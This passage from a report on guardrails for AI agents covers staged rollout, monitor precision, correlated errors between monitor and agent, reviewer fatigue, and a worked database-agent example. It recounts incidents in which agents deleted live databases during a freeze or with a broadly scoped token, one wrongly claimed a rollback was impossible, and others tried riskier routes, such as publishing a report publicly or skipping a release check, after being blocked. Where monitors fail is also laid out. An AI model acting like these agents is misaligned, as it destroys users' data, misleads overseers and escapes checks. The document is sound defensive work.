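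Silent running can expose faults before they cause harm. On its first live run, Wu's program misclassified repeated star ratings as meaningless filler, which would have caused a false alarm every day. Wu fixed this before the program could affect anything, and it then ran for 26 days without an alarm. But silent running can't test how the agent would respond to a correction, so stage 3 includes trials in a copy.

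Wu had set the conditions for moving on before reading the data, so that the wish to launch the program couldn't influence them. Wu then found that the switch meant to give the program authority wasn't connected. According to the first day's reports after the repair, the program's findings affected the system's quality scores, but the scores hadn't changed. A company should therefore test that each increase or withdrawal of authority takes effect.

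In its first 12 days with authority, the program raised no alarms. Wu reported its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined rather than perfect. A quiet period may mean nothing went wrong or the monitor missed something. Planted dangers can help distinguish the two.

A pile-up of questions in stage 3 is a sign to step back, because overloaded teams may bypass the guardrail or approve its requests mechanically (*VeriWeave Govern*, 2026).

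### When a change makes old evidence weaker

A clean record applies only to the particular agent, guardrail and set of tools that produced it. A new model may take different risks, which changes how many alarms are genuine, and may react differently to being corrected. A new fallback policy changes how often corrections work.

When Zhao, Xu and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged runs, it reproduced none of them, though the original model reproduced them all. In another of their tests, agents that were told about the guardrail abandoned tasks more often than expected from the old logs.

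Old evidence still has some value. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that safe driving by one version of a car counts fully towards the next only if the new version is certain to be no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much a car's safe driving in winter should count as evidence for summer. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 safe winter scenarios counted as much as about 120 summer ones. The car itself stayed the same, so the figure doesn't apply to a new AI model, where confidence that nothing has become worse may be much lower.

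How much testing a guardrail must repeat depends on what changed. If only the monitor's alarm threshold changed, engineers can replay the old scores to count the new alarms. If the model changed, the guardrail should return to running silently, and the system should refuse unsafe actions in the meantime if stopping is safe. A new remedy needs new trials in a copy before the guardrail uses it on live data, even if the monitor is the same.

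## Applying the findings to an AI agent that runs a database

Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of its customer database. The agent corrects records, changes table structures, issues refunds and manages the passwords that other programs use to connect. The operator is a database administrator who also has other work. One afternoon the guardrail raises four alarms. The agent is about to delete live data, a half-finished change is making customers' orders fail, a database password has appeared on a public page, and the agent has queued an unusual batch of refunds.

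### Two databases that agents deleted

The first of these alarms has real precedents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but evidently nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

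The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that it did work. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's answer. Replit's chief executive said the company was separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

A deletion in April 2026 is better documented because the hosting company published its own account. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to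 hold the live database.

Railway, the host, explains how this was possible in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a delete command directly to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to give Railway instructions. Anyone deleting the volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately.

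Euronews (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. According to Information Age, PocketOS's latest backups were on the same volume, and its founder at first believed the newest recoverable copy was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data and gave its API the same 48-hour undo as its website.

### Four alarms and four responses

The shop's guardrail could handle its four alarms as follows, assuming it has already earned the authority to make reversible corrections:

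| | Pending deletion of live data | Change stuck halfway | Password on a public page | Unusual refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Seconds after the command runs | Harm has begun | Possibly minutes | None until the money leaves |
| Reversibility | A block is easy to lift, but a deletion may be permanent | Good, if the rollback works | A new password restores access, but nobody can recall stolen data | A hold is easy to lift, but sent money is hard to recover |
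| Confidence | High that the data is live | High that orders are failing | High once a test login succeeds | Low, since the refunds may be proper |
| Response | Refuse | Run a tested rollback | Revoke, and tell the operator at once | Hold and ask |
| Authority | Guardrail over agent, administrator over both | Guardrail, for one attempt | Guardrail | Customer service manager |
| Override | Administrator approves this one deletion | Administrator can pause between steps | Administrator issues a new password | Manager releases all, some or none |

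#### The deletion

Refusing is enough here because the command hasn't run, so a false alarm causes only a delay. To correct the command, the guardrail would have to guess whether the agent meant to delete a test copy, a few old records or nothing.

The block has to be in the database or the host's API. An instruction to the agent did not protect Lemkin's data, and the safeguards on Railway's website did not protect PocketOS because the agent never used the website. Railway's 48-hour undo is a good second safeguard, since it works whichever program sends the command. It can't replace refusing the command, because a deleted database may be offline until someone restores it.

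#### The half-finished change

Suppose the agent is changing a database's *schema*, the structure of its tables and columns, to split the customer name column into a first name and a surname. It makes both new columns required, then stops before updating the order form. The form still sends a single name, so the database rejects every order.

The agent has already stopped, so the guardrail should run a script that reverses the completed steps. Restoring last night's copy of the database would also get orders working, but it would erase everything customers did today.

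Suppose customers attempt 40 orders a minute, the script takes two minutes, and the administrator takes 20 minutes to respond. The shop loses 80 orders if the guardrail runs the script at once and 880 if it waits for the administrator. But if the script failed and took the shop offline for 30 hours, the shop would lose 72,000 orders. If the administrator would spot a bad script before running it, the guardrail should act alone only if the script fails less than about 1.1% of the time. If the administrator would run the same script without checking it, the only effect of waiting is to lose another 800 orders.

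The guardrail should therefore block a schema change until both the change and its rollback have worked on a recent copy of the database. Showing that the failure rate is near 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, which a company can build up by rehearsing routine changes. The agent should also postpone any step that the rollback script can't reverse, such as deleting the old name column, until the new columns have worked for a few days.

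The guardrail should use the shop's own count of rejected orders to confirm the failures. It shouldn't ask the agent whether a rollback is possible, because Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that it wasn't.

#### The exposed password

Blocking the agent's next action doesn't stop anyone from using a password that is already public. Suppose a leak does 100 units of harm, revoking the password prevents 90% of it, and a needless revocation does 20 units more harm than a needless stop. By the earlier decision rule, revoking is better than stopping if more than about 18% of alarms are genuine. The guardrail can make a far better decision by trying to log in with the exposed password, which shows whether it still works.

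A needless or badly timed revocation does more harm if many programs share the credential. PocketOS's token is an extreme case, since it gave access to the whole account. Leaving such a token active would put everything in the account at risk, while revoking it could stop every program that relied on it. Giving each program its own narrow credential reduces both kinds of harm. Abdelwahab likewise recommends tokens whose access matches the task.

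The message to the administrator should name the programs that have lost access. After the guardrail revokes the password, the administrator also needs to check who had used it.

#### The refunds

The agent normally issues about five refunds a day and has now queued 180, worth $9,000. The monitor can detect that this is unusual, but not whether there is a legitimate cause, such as the recall of a faulty kettle. Holding the refunds for a few hours does little harm, and there is no obvious safer action to substitute for them.

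Experience with a guardrail for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that a model shouldn't decide this by itself. The guardrail is a *classifier*, a model that labels each action as one to allow or block. In most of the missed dangers that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examined, the classifier had recognised the risk but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A person may have information that the model lacks. For example, a customer service manager would know about a recall.

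The guardrail should ask one question about the whole batch instead of 180 separate ones, and let ordinary refunds continue. If nobody answers within a few hours, the batch should stay on hold and the question should go to a second named person.

### Findings that carry over

False alarms wear out people who approve an agent's actions, much as they wear out drivers and clinicians. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

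Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own projects. The decline still supports Turan's assumption that reviewers tire. Even at the start, the testers were much less reliable than Turan's simulated reviewer.

Reducing false alarms can let more dangerous actions through for AI agents too. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a second, slower stage cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would raise about 849 false alarms and catch nine of the dangerous actions, while both stages together would raise about 40 and catch eight. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

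#### Seeing the actual state

People overseeing a database run by an AI agent also need to see the database's actual state. Railway kept disaster backups off site, but the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. At Three Mile Island, the instruments indicated that an open valve was closed. In both emergencies, people had to make decisions from a display that was wrong.

People overseeing agents may not notice that they lack the information they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. For the stuck schema change, showing the overseer a count of rejected orders would therefore be more useful than asking them in general terms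 to review the agent's work.

These are studies of people checking an agent, and none of them tests how well people understand what a corrective guardrail has done.

#### Bypasses that become habits

The evidence is strongest for bypasses. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have done this or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". A Python program can do almost anything, including delete a database.

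Users seem to have the same motive as the steam train crews, who wanted to avoid frequent interruptions that usually seemed pointless. Both companies responded partly by interrupting people less. Anthropic's automatic mode also ignores very broad permissions while it is on, which limits the damage from an old, forgotten rule.

### Operators who are elsewhere

A train driver is in the cab when the brakes come on, but the operator of an AI agent may be supervising several other agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at once, and one had delegated small tasks to 20. The developers missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

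The researchers then gave 16 developers a planning tool, a log and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. Developers completed tasks 63% faster and supervised about one more agent at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tools helped them find the agent that needed help but may not have helped them decide what to do about it.

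Questions can also arrive faster than one person can answer them. If each agent asks four questions an hour and each question takes five minutes to answer, three agents fill the operator's hour. With a fourth agent, the backlog grows by 20 minutes of work every hour. The shop's failing orders can't wait in that backlog, although its refunds can.

Automatic review can shorten the queue. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often when a separate agent reviewed requests to act outside its restricted workspace. The operator then gets less practice judging such requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. They draw on research into automation and other uses of AI, which gives reason to expect the same effect in operators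 of AI agents but does not measure it in them.

There is especially little evidence about long tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could review the results easily and didn't need to watch the agents in real time. We can infer little from their experience about an operator who returns after six hours to a database that both an agent and a guardrail have changed.

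### Actions nobody listed in advance

TPWS can stop a train with the same brakes whatever the driver has done wrong, but an AI agent can cause many more kinds of problems. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

This is a bigger problem for the monitor than for the fallback policy. The monitor has to recognise dangers that nobody has foreseen, but the designer can choose a short list of corrections and test each one. Undoing a deletion works the same way whether the agent misread an instruction or misdiagnosed a problem. The shop's guardrail makes only two corrections, revoking a password and running a rehearsed rollback. For anything else, it should refuse or ask.

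A short list doesn't guarantee that the corrections will work. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. A company should therefore practise restoring its backups and count the records that come back. None of the incident reports or company accounts measures how often a correction that worked in a copy fails on a live system. The shop would need that number to estimate r, the chance that a correction prevents the harm.

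### Errors that guardrail and agent share

A guardrail built on a language model may make the same mistake as the agent, especially if both use the same model. The equipment on a railway track, by contrast, isn't affected when a train driver misreads a signal.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to judge actions presented either in a fresh conversation, as if they came from someone else, or as the model's own earlier reply. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve insecure code that an agent had written after reading a malicious instruction. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

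The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, while telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. Tests on prepared examples can therefore make a monitor look better than it is. Judging the action in a fresh conversation largely avoided the problem, so the shop's guardrail should review each command separately instead of asking the agent, at the end of its work, whether the command is safe. Anthropic's classifier also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

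#### Does a different model help?

A fresh conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the models' training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing a guardrail model from another developer helps very little.

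They had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements. Up to 37% of the statements that a pair of models both accepted were false. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false statement, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both accept it) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. When the researchers judged the models by readings of their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Putting those correlations into the formula with invented error rates shows why the difference matters so little:

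| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Halving both error rates helps much more than changing model families. In the measured results, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. When the models' activity was read another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A designer should therefore choose the most accurate monitor available, even if it comes from the same developer as the agent.

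Gorbett and colleagues tested models on short factual statements, so shared errors may be more or less common when models judge database commands. This uncertainty doesn't affect a check that uses no language model. Suppose a misleading file name makes an agent mistake the live database for a test one. A second model that reads the same name might make the same mistake, but a check that reads a fixed label in the live database's own settings would identify it correctly.

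### What a blocked agent tries next

A train stays stopped until someone releases the brakes, but a blocked agent usually keeps working, which is often useful. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing agent refused seven of 10,000 actions by Codex, which then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

After a refusal, an agent may also try something worse without intending to evade the guardrail. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. Another failed a check before releasing software and tried again with a setting that skipped the check. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't work. These agents were responding to ordinary obstacles, so the cases don't show how often a guardrail's refusal would have the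 same effect.

Anthropic's system hands control back to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI's also stops the agent after repeated refusals. These limits wouldn't stop an agent if the guardrail failed to recognise its second attempt as dangerous.

For the shop, the rule against deletion should therefore cover the result as well as the command. An agent that can't delete the customer table might empty it row by row, overwrite it with a test copy or delete the volume that holds it. The database can refuse all of these if it limits how many live records can disappear in an hour, whatever command removes them. The agent's credentials should also not give it access to the backups, so the administrator still has a copy to restore if the agent finds a route nobody thought of.
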